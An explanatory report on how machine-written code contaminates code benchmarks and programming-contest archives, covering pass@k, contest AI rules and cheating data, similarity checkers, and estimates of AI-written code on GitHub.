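# Machine-written solutions in code benchmarks and programming archives since 2022

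## What code benchmarks and solution archives are, and the two kinds of contamination

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems, each with an automatic check, that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. A language model is a system that has learned to continue text by training on large amounts of it, including code. A solution archive is a public store of programs that people submitted as answers to problems. The submission records of contest websites such as Codeforces are the standard example. Benchmarks and archives overlap heavily because researchers copy problems and reference answers from archives to make benchmarks. Developers of coding models also train them on these archives and on much of the code-hosting site GitHub.

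Until about 2021, anyone who downloaded code from a benchmark or solution archive could assume that a person had written it. Coding models then became widely available, and a growing share of what people upload is now machine-written code, meaning code that a model produced all or most of, regardless of who submitted it. Most of it is unlabeled. This makes it harder to measure how well a model codes, since the model may have seen the answers. It also makes it harder to build a detector, a program that judges whether a model wrote a given piece of code, because building one requires reliable examples of human work.

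### Problems, hidden tests and verdicts

Code benchmarks take their form from programming contests. Competitors usually get five to ten problems and roughly three hours, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the paper on a contest-solving system from the AI company DeepMind. Each problem statement sets the task in a story, specifies the input and output, and gives one or more worked examples. The competitor writes a complete program and sends it to an online judge, which compiles it, runs it on hidden tests, and returns a verdict. *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models are changing contests, lists the common verdicts as Accepted, Wrong Answer and Time Limit Exceeded. The tests are hidden because a program can get the worked examples right and still fail on very large or unusual inputs. After the contest,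 the solutions become public so that competitors can learn from each other.

In a benchmark, the model takes the competitor's place. It receives the problem statement and writes a program, which the researchers run on the tests. If the program passes all of them, the problem counts as solved.

A program can pass all of a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. The AlphaCode team checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems per dataset, and found that 60% were wrong on APPS and 30% on HumanEval. Such errors are hard to avoid when problems come from contest sites. Codeforces, for instance, does not fully display test cases longer than about 400 characters, so anyone who copies a problem gets only some of its tests. For their own dataset, the team generated more tests by altering existing inputs and keeping those on which 30 correct solutions agreed. They also removed problems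 with too few tests. Together, these changes cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%.

### What pass@k means

The usual score is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k programs written by the model for a problem passes every test, averaged over all problems. One could generate exactly k programs and look, but the result would jump about from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and calculate for each problem

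pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible picks of k programs that contain no working one.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. Then pass@1 is 3 in 10, or 0.30. For pass@5 there are 252 ways to pick 5 programs out of 10, and 21 of those picks consist of failures only, so the score is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.)

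A model's score can therefore depend heavily on k. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Pan and colleagues object that real contests penalise wrong submissions, so a large k allows a model many wrong guesses for which a human competitor would be penalised. AlphaCode's score was a compromise, because the system could generate any number of programs but submit only ten per problem.

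### The main benchmarks and archives

Most of the raw material comes from four sites. GitHub, which opened in 2008, hosts whole software projects with their histories. Codeforces, founded in 2009, is the largest contest site, and its rating system is now commonly used to measure models. AtCoder, a Tokyo company established in June 2012, runs the main Japanese contest site. LeetCode, founded in 2015, offers practice problems for job interviews and holds weekly contests. Most of the datasets below draw on these and similar sites.

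- APPS (May 2021) has 10,000 problems from contest and practice sites. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) describes its 232,421 reference solutions as "written by humans".
- CodeNet (May 2021) is a research collection more than a test. Puri, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *CodeNet*, gathered 13.9 million submissions to 4,053 problems from AtCoder and a second Japanese judge, AIZU.
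- HumanEval (July 2021) consists of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP, or Mostly Basic Programming Problems (August 2021), has 974 beginners' tasks in Python. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had crowdworkers write them, with three tests apiece, which the model gets to see in its instructions.
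- CodeContests (early 2022) is the AlphaCode team's dataset: 13,328 training problems, and 282 newer Codeforces problems for validation and testing.
- SWE-bench (October 2023) moves from puzzles to maintenance. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took 2,294 reported issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub; the model must change the project's code so that the project's own tests pass.
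- TACO (December 2023), by Li, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *TACO*, has 26,443 problems and about 1.5 million Python solutions.
- LiveCodeBench (March 2024) keeps growing. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collect new problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and record the release date of each, so that they can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.

HumanEval was written by hand to avoid contamination. Chen and colleagues had trained Codex on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories already held solutions to Codeforces problems, so a test made of contest problems would have partly tested memory. However, they then published HumanEval on GitHub with its answers.

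The contest datasets also reuse one another's data. CodeContests incorporates CodeNet, and TACO incorporates both APPS and CodeContests; only 29.5% of TACO's problems came from a new crawl. A wrong label in an early dataset can therefore reappear in later ones under another name, without anyone having rechecked the file.

### One word, two problems

*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) uses "contamination" to mean benchmark data that appears in a model's training data. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) also includes cases where developers choose among versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Benchmark leakage is contamination in the narrower sense, counting reworded copies as well as exact ones. It makes scores unreliable whether a person or a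 machine wrote the leaked answer.

People also use "contamination" for machine-written code that an archive or dataset records as human, even when no benchmark is involved. A clearer name for this is mislabelled human code. It is a form of label noise (wrong labels in the data used to train or test a program), and it first harms the detectors trained on it.

Both kinds of contamination can come from a single file, as this invented example shows. In March 2025 a contest site publishes a new problem, "Lanterns". One competitor pastes the statement into a chatbot and submits the program it returns, although most major sites ban this during contests. The program passes all the hidden tests and receives the verdict "Accepted". When the contest ends, the site publishes it with thousands of others.

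CodeNet's fields are fairly typical of what such a site stores about a submission: user, date, programming language, verdict, running time, memory and file size. None of them records how the code was written. In June a research group downloads every accepted solution to "Lanterns", removes near-duplicates and strips out the comments, as TACO did with its solutions. This deletes any comment that might have shown that a chatbot wrote the program. The group then releases the collection as human solutions to contest problems.

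Two other groups download the collection in July. The first is building a detector and uses the machine-written "Lanterns" program as an example of human code, so the detector's data now contains mislabelled human code. The second is training a new coding model and adds the whole collection to its training data. In the autumn the new model scores highly on a benchmark that includes "Lanterns", partly because of benchmark leakage, since the model trained on an answer to that problem. The new model has also trained on synthetic data, which is training examples that a model generated, but its developers didn't know that the collection contained an older model's output.

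If the competitor had written the program unaided, the leak would still have happened, but the label would have been right. The two kinds of contamination therefore need different remedies. A benchmark is safest with problems published after the model's training data ends, while a detector is safest with human code from before coding models existed.

Permission to reuse a submission does not establish who wrote it, because a user can consent to the reuse of a program that a chatbot wrote. AtCoder's terms as of April 2021 left copyright with users and did not expressly allow outsiders to reuse submissions for machine learning. A revision of 29 June 2026 provides for supplying submissions for that purpose with the user's consent, according to an updated version of *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025).

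### Why 2022 is the usual dividing line

Researchers who need human code often take only what was online before 2022 or thereabouts. The releases behind that choice are these:

- June 2021: GitHub announces a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code inside the programmer's editor.
- July 2021: OpenAI publishes the paper on Codex, a version of which powers Copilot.
- February 2022: DeepMind announces AlphaCode, which would have placed on average within the top 54.3% of competitors in simulated Codeforces contests. *Programming Is Hard* (2022), a paper on code generation in teaching, adds that outsiders could not use it.
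- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and anyone with a browser can ask for a program.
- Late 2024: reasoning models arrive, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering and do far better on contest problems.
- From 2025: coding agents come into wide use. They edit files, run tests and propose changes to a project with little supervision.

AlphaCode showed that a model could perform about as well as ordinary competitors, but the public had no access to it, so few of its solutions can have entered the archives. ChatGPT, released to the public at the end of November 2022, could add many more. If the only concern were contest answers written entirely by a chatbot, that date would be easier to defend as a cutoff than the start of 2022.

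For other code, even January 2022 is too late a cutoff to be strictly safe. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that a small group of testers was already using Copilot when its preview began, and quoted GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, as saying that hundreds of developers inside the company used it daily. Their code was mostly a mix of typed and suggested text, which no cutoff date sorts well. The training data in CodeContests ends on 14 July 2021, about two weeks after the preview began, and its test problems date from late September 2021 onwards. It probably contains very little machine-written code, because the models of 2021 solved only a few per cent of contest problems. Machine-written code is harder to rule out in TACO, which appeared more than a year after ChatGPT and still took the majority of code on contest sites to be "manually authored". That may well have been true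 of the majority in 2023, but it doesn't help to decide whether a particular file was machine-written.

### Measuring a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of machine-written samples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written samples that it wrongly flags. Its precision is the share of flagged samples that are machine-written. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and the true positive rate are high. Prevalence is the actual share of machine-written code in the collection and does not depend on the detector.

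Prevalence matters more than newcomers tend to expect. Take a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and run it on 10,000 programs:

| Prevalence | Machine-written, flagged | Human-written, flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 |

The detector is the same in every row. The top row represents an equal number of human and machine samples, as in many test sets. An F1 score from such a set doesn't directly apply to an archive where machine-written code is rare.

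In papers on code generation, a "false positive" is a wrong program that passes the tests. The 60% and 4% in the AlphaCode paper are false positive rates in this sense, not rates for detectors.

Measuring either of a detector's rates also requires knowing who wrote each sample. If a test set labels the "Lanterns" program "human", a detector that correctly flags it as machine-written is counted as making a false positive.

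## How machine-written solutions enter programming-contest archives

The competitor in the "Lanterns" example broke the rules by pasting a problem into a chatbot during a contest. Groups on messaging apps also sell and share solutions while a contest is running. Other machine-written code reaches the archives within the rules, when people practise on old problems with a model's help or researchers submit a model's programs to the live judge to see how it scores.

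The Codeforces API, like CodeNet, has no field for how the author produced the code. Codeforces does distinguish five types of participant: official contestants, people competing outside the official standings, people practising, "virtual" participants who replay an old contest against the clock, and managers. A collector can use these types to leave out practice submissions, but not to distinguish a person's work from a model's.

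### What the sites allow

Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, announced the site's AI rule in September 2024. During a rated round, contestants may not give a model all or part of a problem to get code or a description of a solution, or ask it to diagnose a rejected submission. They may use a model to translate the statement, write boilerplate such as input-reading functions, and complete minor bits of syntax. The rule also applies to unofficial entrants. Outside contests, anyone may use AI freely.

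AtCoder is stricter and has changed its rules more often. It runs three series of algorithm contests, in rising order of difficulty: Beginner (ABC), Regular (ARC) and Grand (AGC). AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* restricted only ABC, on the grounds that the other two series demanded more flexible thinking. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024) extended the restrictions to ARC, and *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended them to AGC.

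| AtCoder series | Until November 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (ABC) | Restricted from 2024 | No AI for solving; completion allowed for typing speed | No generative AI except for translation |
| Regular (ARC) | Unrestricted | Same as ABC | Same as ABC |
| Grand (AGC) | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Same as ABC |

The date of a contest matters as much as its rules to anyone collecting code. A program from an AGC in the summer of 2025 may contain model-written code that broke no rule. After one such contest, AGC 073, the series' administrator, maroonrk, apologised to the participants but planned to keep the results rated, because penalising something the rules had not restricted would have felt like a retroactive law.

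The current rules also allow contestants to submit programs that are partly machine-written. AtCoder (2025) bans AI code completion and AI translation between programming languages during a contest, but lets contestants use material they generated with AI beforehand. Many contestants keep a personal library of standard algorithms to paste from, and a model may have written some of it. Codeforces allows contestants to have a model write the boilerplate.

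AtCoder also runs Heuristic Contests (AHC), in which competitors look for good solutions to optimisation problems whose best solution is impractical to find. These contests have their own rules, which changed in 2026. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans conversational AI from the short contests and permits only specified code-completion features. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) raised the possibility of splitting the long contests into two divisions, one for humans only and one for humans with AI. If AtCoder adopts this split, a submission's division will give a collector some information about authorship, which no field in the Codeforces record does.

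Pan and colleagues interviewed six official stewards, the people who police contests, and found broad agreement across platforms that submitting model-generated code during a contest counts as plagiarism. Penalties range from warnings and short suspensions to permanent bans, but the rule is harder to enforce. One official steward described scanning thousands of submissions after each monthly contest on Luogu, a large Chinese site, and said "we can catch two hundred AI cheaters in a single evening", but a week later they return with new accounts. When a user asked Mirzayanov about AI that writes a different program each time, he answered that Codeforces also can't tell whether a contestant has a whole team supplying ideas, and that no online contest can enforce all of its rules strictly.

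### What remains after a removal

When Codeforces removes a contestant for cheating, it takes them out of the official standings and changes the verdict on their submissions to "Skipped", but it does not delete the record. Pan and colleagues downloaded contest logs years after some of the contests and still found the removed entrants and their skipped submissions. The user green-eyeliner, who reads other people's solutions after contests, also described finding entrants with "Skipped" against every submission. Neither account establishes that the text of every such program stays readable.

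Whether a dataset includes the removed programs, and with what verdict, depends on when and how someone collects it. A collector who takes only accepted programs some weeks after the contest will miss the removed ones because their verdict has changed. One who downloads programs on the night of the contest gets them while they are still marked "Accepted". A third, who also collects failed attempts, gets the removed programs with a verdict that is easy to misread.

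The "Skipped" verdict is easy to misread because it does not always indicate cheating. According to a reply on mac_7's blog from about ten years ago, if someone submits a second solution after the first has passed the preliminary tests, Codeforces judges only the last one and skips the earlier one. During the year-end round of 2025, the site briefly displayed resubmissions and cheating differently. pilliamw (2025), in *Extra Details for "Skipped" Verdicts?*, asked Codeforces to make the distinction permanent, with "Obsolete" for resubmissions and "Disqualified" for cheating. That would help, although "Disqualified" would still cover programs copied from a friend as well as those from a chatbot.

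The ranks that researchers download can also be out of date after a disqualification. Codeforces records a contestant's rank when it updates ratings and, according to its documentation, does not correct that rank if someone above them is disqualified later.

### What the sanction figures can and cannot measure

Pan and colleagues collected the most extensive data on rule-breaking. Between May and August 2025 they interviewed 37 people: contestants, problem setters, coaches and stewards, some of whom held more than one role. They also surveyed 207 contestants and downloaded the logs of 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025. The logs cover 4,844,702 participations (one person entering one contest) and 64,277,033 submissions.

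In the survey, 89% agreed that using AI in an official contest is essentially cheating, and 88% were willing to follow whatever rules the organisers set. Only about 61% trusted organisers to enforce them fairly. Respondents reported little use of AI during contests, but the study acknowledges that people who cheat have reason not to admit it. One interviewee who had denounced AI cheating later appeared in a volunteer-run database of AI cheaters. The contestant admitted borrowing ideas from classmates in a computer lab but denied using a model. If so, the database mistook help from classmates for AI use.

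For the contest logs, the study defines two rates. The severe-cheater rate is the share of entrants whom the archive lists as out of competition and who have at least one skipped submission. The mild-cheater rate is the share who remain in the standings but have at least one skipped submission. Codeforces groups its rounds by skill, with Division 1 for the strongest contestants. The severe rate was:

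- 2–3% in Divisions 3 and 4;
- about 1.8% in Division 2;
- 0.18% in Division 1.

Pan and colleagues compared the contests before and after 14 September 2024, the date of the AI rule, and found no jump in the rate, which fell slightly in Divisions 2 and 3. The news site The Decoder reported that the rule followed the release of OpenAI's o1, a model that reached a rating of 1807 in simulated Codeforces contests and outperformed 93% of competitors. The comparison can't separate the rule's deterrent effect from the effect of a much better cheating tool released at about the same time, and it misses cheating that nobody caught. It therefore doesn't establish that the rule made no difference or that AI cheating wasn't growing.

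The severe rate may also count people who did not cheat. Codeforces lets strong users enter lower-division rounds unofficially, as out-of-competition participants. If one of them resubmits a solution that had already passed the preliminary tests, the earlier submission becomes "Skipped", and that person meets both parts of the definition. Division 1 has few such entrants, so part of the large gap between the divisions could come from the definition. The mild rate is even more prone to this error, since any official contestant who resubmits in this way would count.

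A steward of another platform gave Pan and colleagues summaries of ten recent contests. The platform typically sanctioned under 2% of entrants for cheating, and it reversed only a handful of its thousands of sanctions. The researchers take this as evidence that false accusations are almost nonexistent. But stewards also told them that appeals in AI cases rarely succeed, so the few reversals are weak evidence of how many accusations were wrong.

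### Python and regular timing

Because official sanctions miss so much, Pan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of automation in the same logs. One is the Python share of a contest:

Python share = accepted submissions in Python / all accepted submissions

Most contestants write in C++, which runs faster than Python, so a rise in Python might mean that more of them are submitting code written by a tool. After September 2024, the Python share rose markedly in all divisions, with large relative gains in the middle and upper ones. But Python has also become more common in teaching and among contestants generally, and the study calls the measure coarse and noisy.

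The other sign is regular timing. For each contestant with at least three accepted submissions, the researchers took the gaps between those submissions and calculated the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean of the gaps

A CV of zero means perfectly even gaps. Pan and colleagues classify a CV below 0.2 as highly uniform and one below 0.05 as extremely uniform. The number of contestants below 0.2 grew sharply in Division 2, Division 4 and the Educational rounds, and tens of thousands were below 0.05. The researchers give this measure more weight than the Python share and regard it as a conservative lower bound on automation.

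That seems too strong, because the thresholds are loose for anyone with only a few accepted solutions. Three solutions leave two gaps. If these are 12 and 17 minutes, the mean is 14.5, the standard deviation is 2.5 and the CV is 0.17, which is low enough to count as highly uniform. The CV of two gaps a and b is |a − b| / (a + b). If the middle solution is equally likely to arrive at any moment between the first and the last, the CV is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One such contestant in five would be below 0.2 by chance, and one in twenty below 0.05.

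With 4.8 million participations, chance alone could easily produce tens of thousands of extreme cases. Chance doesn't by itself explain the growth, but the study reports the number of contestants rather than their share, and that number would also rise if more people entered or if more of them solved exactly three problems. Scripts and chatbots may well account for some of the increase, but the timing data can't show how much, or which programs a model wrote.

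### One contestant's count

A smaller piece of evidence comes from Goodbye 2025, the Codeforces year-end round. ink65536 (2026), in *Goodbye 2025*, noticed that their rank improved from 3141 to 3017 after the site recalculated the results without cheaters, which means it had removed 124 people ranked above them. The post puts this at 4.13% of top contestants, dividing 124 by a round 3,000. As a share of the 3,140 people who had been ahead, it is just under 4%.

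The post attributes all 124 removals to AI but gives no evidence for this. Codeforces also removes people for copying from one another and for other violations, and a change in rank doesn't show why someone was removed. The figure also isn't evidence that cheating has doubled since Pan and colleagues' 1.8%. Their rate covers every entrant in a Division 2 contest, including the many who solve little, whereas this count covers only people who finished above one fairly successful contestant, where cheaters whose answers work are more likely to be.

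### Why similarity checkers miss generated code

Contest sites and universities had tools for catching copied programs long before chatbots. The best known is MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), which Alex Aiken developed in 1994. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) describes how it compares every pair of submissions to an assignment and reports the most similar ones. MOSS first removes differences in names and layout from each program. It then cuts the result into short overlapping pieces, turns each piece into a number, and keeps a selection of the numbers as the program's fingerprint. Two programs that share many of these numbers probably share code.

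This works well when one contestant has copied from another, since both programs are in the collection. But a solution that a model wrote from scratch has no original for the checker to find. Dickey cites experiments in which ChatGPT's programs were often less similar to students' programs than the students' programs were to each other. A larger collection doesn't solve this. Kattis, a judge that many universities use, compares each new submission with every earlier one, but it can still find a match only if a similar program is already there.

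Similarity checkers catch some machine-written code, when several contestants give the same problem to the same model and get nearly the same answer. The Codeforces rule relies on this, treating matching code as evidence of cheating unless that code was public before the round. At most, a match shows a common source, which may be a model, a friend or a seller, and solutions to short problems may match without one. Dickey reports an exercise with solutions of about ten lines on which MOSS flagged 93% of submissions as similar, without any evidence of cheating, because there were few sensible ways to write the program.

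One of Pan and colleagues' interviewees, who helps run beginners' contests, had seen users rely on AI across thirty contests without being flagged automatically. Stewards therefore read code by hand, use tip-offs from other users and, in some lower divisions, run detectors that check for a model's style.

### Solutions that circulate in chat groups

People traded contest solutions before chatbots existed. Interviewees told Pan and colleagues about large groups on the messaging app Telegram where people leak or sell answers during a contest. A model writes some of these answers. Skilled contestants write others, which a model then rewrites before they reach the buyer, so much of the final text is machine-written even though a person devised the algorithm.

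Volunteers tested how far such answers spread by planting deliberately fragile solutions in the groups. Hundreds of contest submissions then failed on the same test case, the one the planted program could not handle. This is better evidence than most on the subject, because unrelated programs would be unlikely to all fail there. It shows that the submissions had a common source, but not how much of their text a model had written.

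The archive files each of these programs under the account that submitted it, like any other submission. If the site catches the buyer, it changes the verdict to "Skipped". Otherwise the verdict stays "Accepted", and a dataset may end up with many programs that look like independent human solutions but were derived from a single one. Volunteer groups keep their own lists of offenders, with linked evidence and a second review. One list had to remove a group of false accusations based on a single coding habit common in model output. These lists are not part of the archive, so someone who downloads only the submissions won't get them.

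### Practice on old problems

Codeforces and AtCoder both allow unrestricted use of AI on past problems. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 43% of contestants used language models in training at least occasionally and 25% did so often. Weaker contestants used them more. Most described asking for hints, explanations and help with bugs, which suggests that much of the resulting code was written partly by a person and partly by a model. The survey doesn't show how many contestants submitted a model's answer outright.

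Submitting machine-written solutions to practice problems isn't cheating, so no site removes them, and those that pass the tests keep their "Accepted" verdict permanently. Nothing deters people from submitting more, so over time practice could easily contribute more machine-written code than cheating does. Codeforces labels these submissions as practice, so a collector can exclude them by checking the participant type, but this also excludes a lot of good human-written code. Old problems are affected too, since someone can solve a 2012 problem with a chatbot in 2026, and the archive will store that program alongside human solutions from 2012.

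### Code from researchers and problem setters

Researchers use live judges because the full set of hidden tests is often available nowhere else. The AlphaCode team submitted its system's chosen programs to Codeforces to work out where the system would have placed. CodeElo, a 2025 benchmark from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, automatically submits a model's programs to Codeforces and uses the verdicts to calculate a rating comparable with a human's.

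Some systems compete in live contests. The Japanese company Sakana AI entered its ALE-Agent in a heuristic contest in May 2025. The agent came 21st among about 1,000 people, according to the company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Sakana AI also reported that the agent finished first in a later contest, AHC 058, ahead of 804 human participants.

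A careful collector could exclude these entries by account name, because researchers disclose them. But researchers usually identify the model's account in a paper or a blog post, not in the submission record. They break no rule when they submit the programs to old problems or to contests that admit AI, so the site has no reason to remove them. These programs are probably far less common than practice solutions, but they tend to be good, so a dataset that favours accepted or high-scoring programs will favour them too.

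Even a contest's official solutions may now be machine-written. Setters usually have to supply a reference solution in several programming languages, and two of the seven setters Pan and colleagues interviewed had a model translate theirs, for instance from C++ into Python. Some also let models draft the programs that generate test data. All seven still came up with the problems themselves. Few files in an archive are machine-translated reference solutions, but benchmark builders are especially likely to use them, because a reference solution is the one program in the archive that everybody assumes to be correct.

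### Hard problems no longer guarantee a human author

For a while, a correct solution to a hard problem was fairly good evidence that a person had written it, because the models of 2021 could solve few contest problems, and those were mostly easy. Even later, a former world champion told Pan and colleagues, a leading company's unreleased model solved only 1 of 13 problems at an official contest where the champion was a judge. AtCoder also relied on difficulty in November 2024, when it exempted its hardest series from its AI rules because it planned to set only problems that AI could not solve, but it abandoned that plan within a year.

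A human, Przemysław Dębiak, still won the heuristic contest at the July 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational event for the world's best competitors. He finished ahead of ten other finalists and a system from OpenAI, the event's sponsor (University of Warsaw, 2025).

A year later OpenAI's system won both the heuristic and algorithm contests. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favour humans, and Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The system solved all five problems in the seven-hour algorithm contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that this was an exhibition match, with a 600,000-yen award for any finalist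 who beat the AI and finished first.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built outside OpenAI that worked on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main contest for school pupils, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human. A much smaller model from the same project, with 30 billion parameters, passed the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 problems, so gold-medal performance does not require the largest models.

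Some contestants believe Division 1 has already changed. In April 2026 a commenter on DNR's blog guessed that more than a fifth of the Division 1 top 100 were cheaters even after the official removals. This guess isn't based on a count, and the 0.18% that Pan and colleagues found can't be used to test it, because their data end in 2025 and include only people whom Codeforces caught. Um_nik, who coordinates rounds for Codeforces, says the site's rules for problem authors contain nothing about making problems resistant to AI, and doubts they ever will.

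In 2023, someone who wanted human code could have kept only the solutions to very hard problems and got a collection with little machine-written code. The same filter may now select for machine-written code. Two of the five algorithm problems at the 2026 finals in Tokyo had no solution from any of the 12 human finalists, so the only contest solutions to those two were machine-written.

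## How much public code is machine-written, and how it is estimated

Most estimates of how much public code is machine-written concern GitHub, because it holds more evidence of how code was produced than contest archives, which hold almost none. GitHub stores each project, called a repository, with its history of commits. A commit is a saved set of changes with an author's name, a date and a short message. Contributors often propose their commits to a project as a pull request, which its maintainers review and may merge. Coding tools leave marks in commits, pull requests and files, and researchers can use these marks to make their estimates.

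Researchers estimate how much public code is machine-written by running a classifier over the code, counting the marks that tools leave, or searching for comments where developers mention a model. The results range from under 7% of commits to over 40% of pull requests, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies count.

### A classifier trained on rewritten functions

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on labelled examples to recognise machine-written Python functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). They then ran it on more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers.

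Their roughly 4,000 human examples came mostly from before coding models existed. Some were functions that people had put on GitHub in 2018. The rest were reference solutions from HumanEval and its multilingual extension, HumanEval-X, which the team added so that the human examples would not all date from one year. They created a machine-written counterpart for each human function in two steps. One model described in words what the function did, took in and returned. A separate model then wrote new code from that description alone. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

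Because the examples are paired, the human and machine-written halves of the training data cover the same tasks. If the human examples had been web servers and the machine-written ones contest puzzles, the classifier could have scored well by recognising the task.

The classifier reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.964 on functions held back from training. This means a randomly chosen machine-written function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one about 96% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. AUC does not determine the error rates, which depend on the score chosen as the cutoff for labeling a function machine-written.

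The held-out functions also came from the same sources and three models as the training data. The classifier may do worse on real projects, which contain code from many other models, often edited by a person.

Daniotti and colleagues counted only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. Their estimate therefore covers new or almost entirely rewritten functions, and leaves out small edits and code outside functions. In the published version, models write an estimated 29% of such functions by US developers. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the institute that led the study, puts the US share at around 5% in 2022 and nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024. It gives lower figures for five other countries:

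- France, 24%;
- Germany, 23%;
- India, 20%;
- Russia, 15%;
- China, 12%.

In one place the summary dates the country figures to early 2025, but its chart ends in 2024. The US figure is the most reliable of the six because the team collected commits from all the US users it could identify, but from only 2,000 programmers per year in each of the other countries. The team took locations from user profiles, so developers who list no location are missing from the data.

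### From a flagged share to a prevalence

The share of code that a classifier flags is not the prevalence, because some flags are wrong and some machine-written code escapes. Call the flagged share q and the prevalence p. The classifier flags machine-written code at its true positive rate (TPR) and human code at its false positive rate (FPR), so

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

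p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 flags 30% of a collection, the estimated prevalence is 0.25 / 0.85, or 0.294. If it flags 10%, the estimate is 0.05 / 0.85, or 0.059. The correction hardly changes the larger figure but reduces the smaller one by about two fifths. At these rates, false alarms and misses cancel out when a third of the code is machine-written. The flagged share overestimates prevalence below that point and underestimates it above.

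Daniotti and colleagues applied this correction, using error rates from their own labelled functions. It works only if those rates also hold for the code they were measuring. Here is what happens to the two estimates above if the real FPR is a little lower or higher than 0.05, with TPR still at 0.90:

| Flagged share q | FPR 0.02 | FPR 0.05 | FPR 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.059 | 0.024 |
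| 0.30 | 0.318 | 0.294 | 0.268 |

A small error in the false positive rate matters much more when machine-written code is rare. The 5% estimate for 2022 is therefore much less certain than the 29% estimate for 2024, since a few percentage points of unnoticed false positives could account for most of the 5% but little of the 29%.

If the TPR is overestimated, the prevalence estimate will be too low. Suppose the classifier detects only 70% of machine-written functions in real projects, because developers use models that were missing from its training data. A flagged share of 30% then corresponds to a prevalence of 38%. Newer models would tend to cause this kind of underestimate, which gets worse each year that nobody retrains the classifier.

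The formula also returns a negative number when the flagged share is below the assumed FPR. In a large collection, this suggests that at least one of the assumed rates is wrong for that code.

### Counting the marks that tools leave

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, did not analyse the code at all. They searched World of Code, an index of more than 180 million repositories from GitHub and other hosts, for attribution traces, the marks that coding tools leave in a project's history. They used snapshots of the index from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and looked for four types of trace:

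- A bot account. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, commits under its own name and email address.
- A signature in the commit message. Replit, an online programming platform, adds "Generated by Replit", which appeared in 385,668 commits in the oldest snapshot.
- A suffix on the author's name. Aider, a tool that runs in a terminal, can add "(aider)" to the developer's own name. The search found 355 such developers with 25,215 commits.
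- A configuration file. Cursor, a code editor with a model built in, left no trace in any commit, but 28,909 projects contained its settings file.

Searching for only one type of trace misses most of the activity. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for the bot account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 commits. But most developers who use Claude Code commit under their own names, and the tool adds a line to the commit message crediting Claude as co-author. When Khosravani and Mockus also searched for those lines, the total rose to 850,157 commits, 30 times as many. In the April 2026 snapshot, the combined search found 25 times as many commits as the search for the bot account alone.

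They describe the larger total as a lower bound, because a developer can use Claude Code without leaving either mark. That is probably right, but some of the matches are wrong. The two researchers labelled 495 items by hand. Bot-account matches were always correct, while message signatures in the October 2025 snapshot were correct 75% of the time across all the tools they checked, or 78% without Replit. If the 78% held for Claude Code, its total would fall to about 660,000. The undercount would still be more than twentyfold, but the factor of 30 is approximate.

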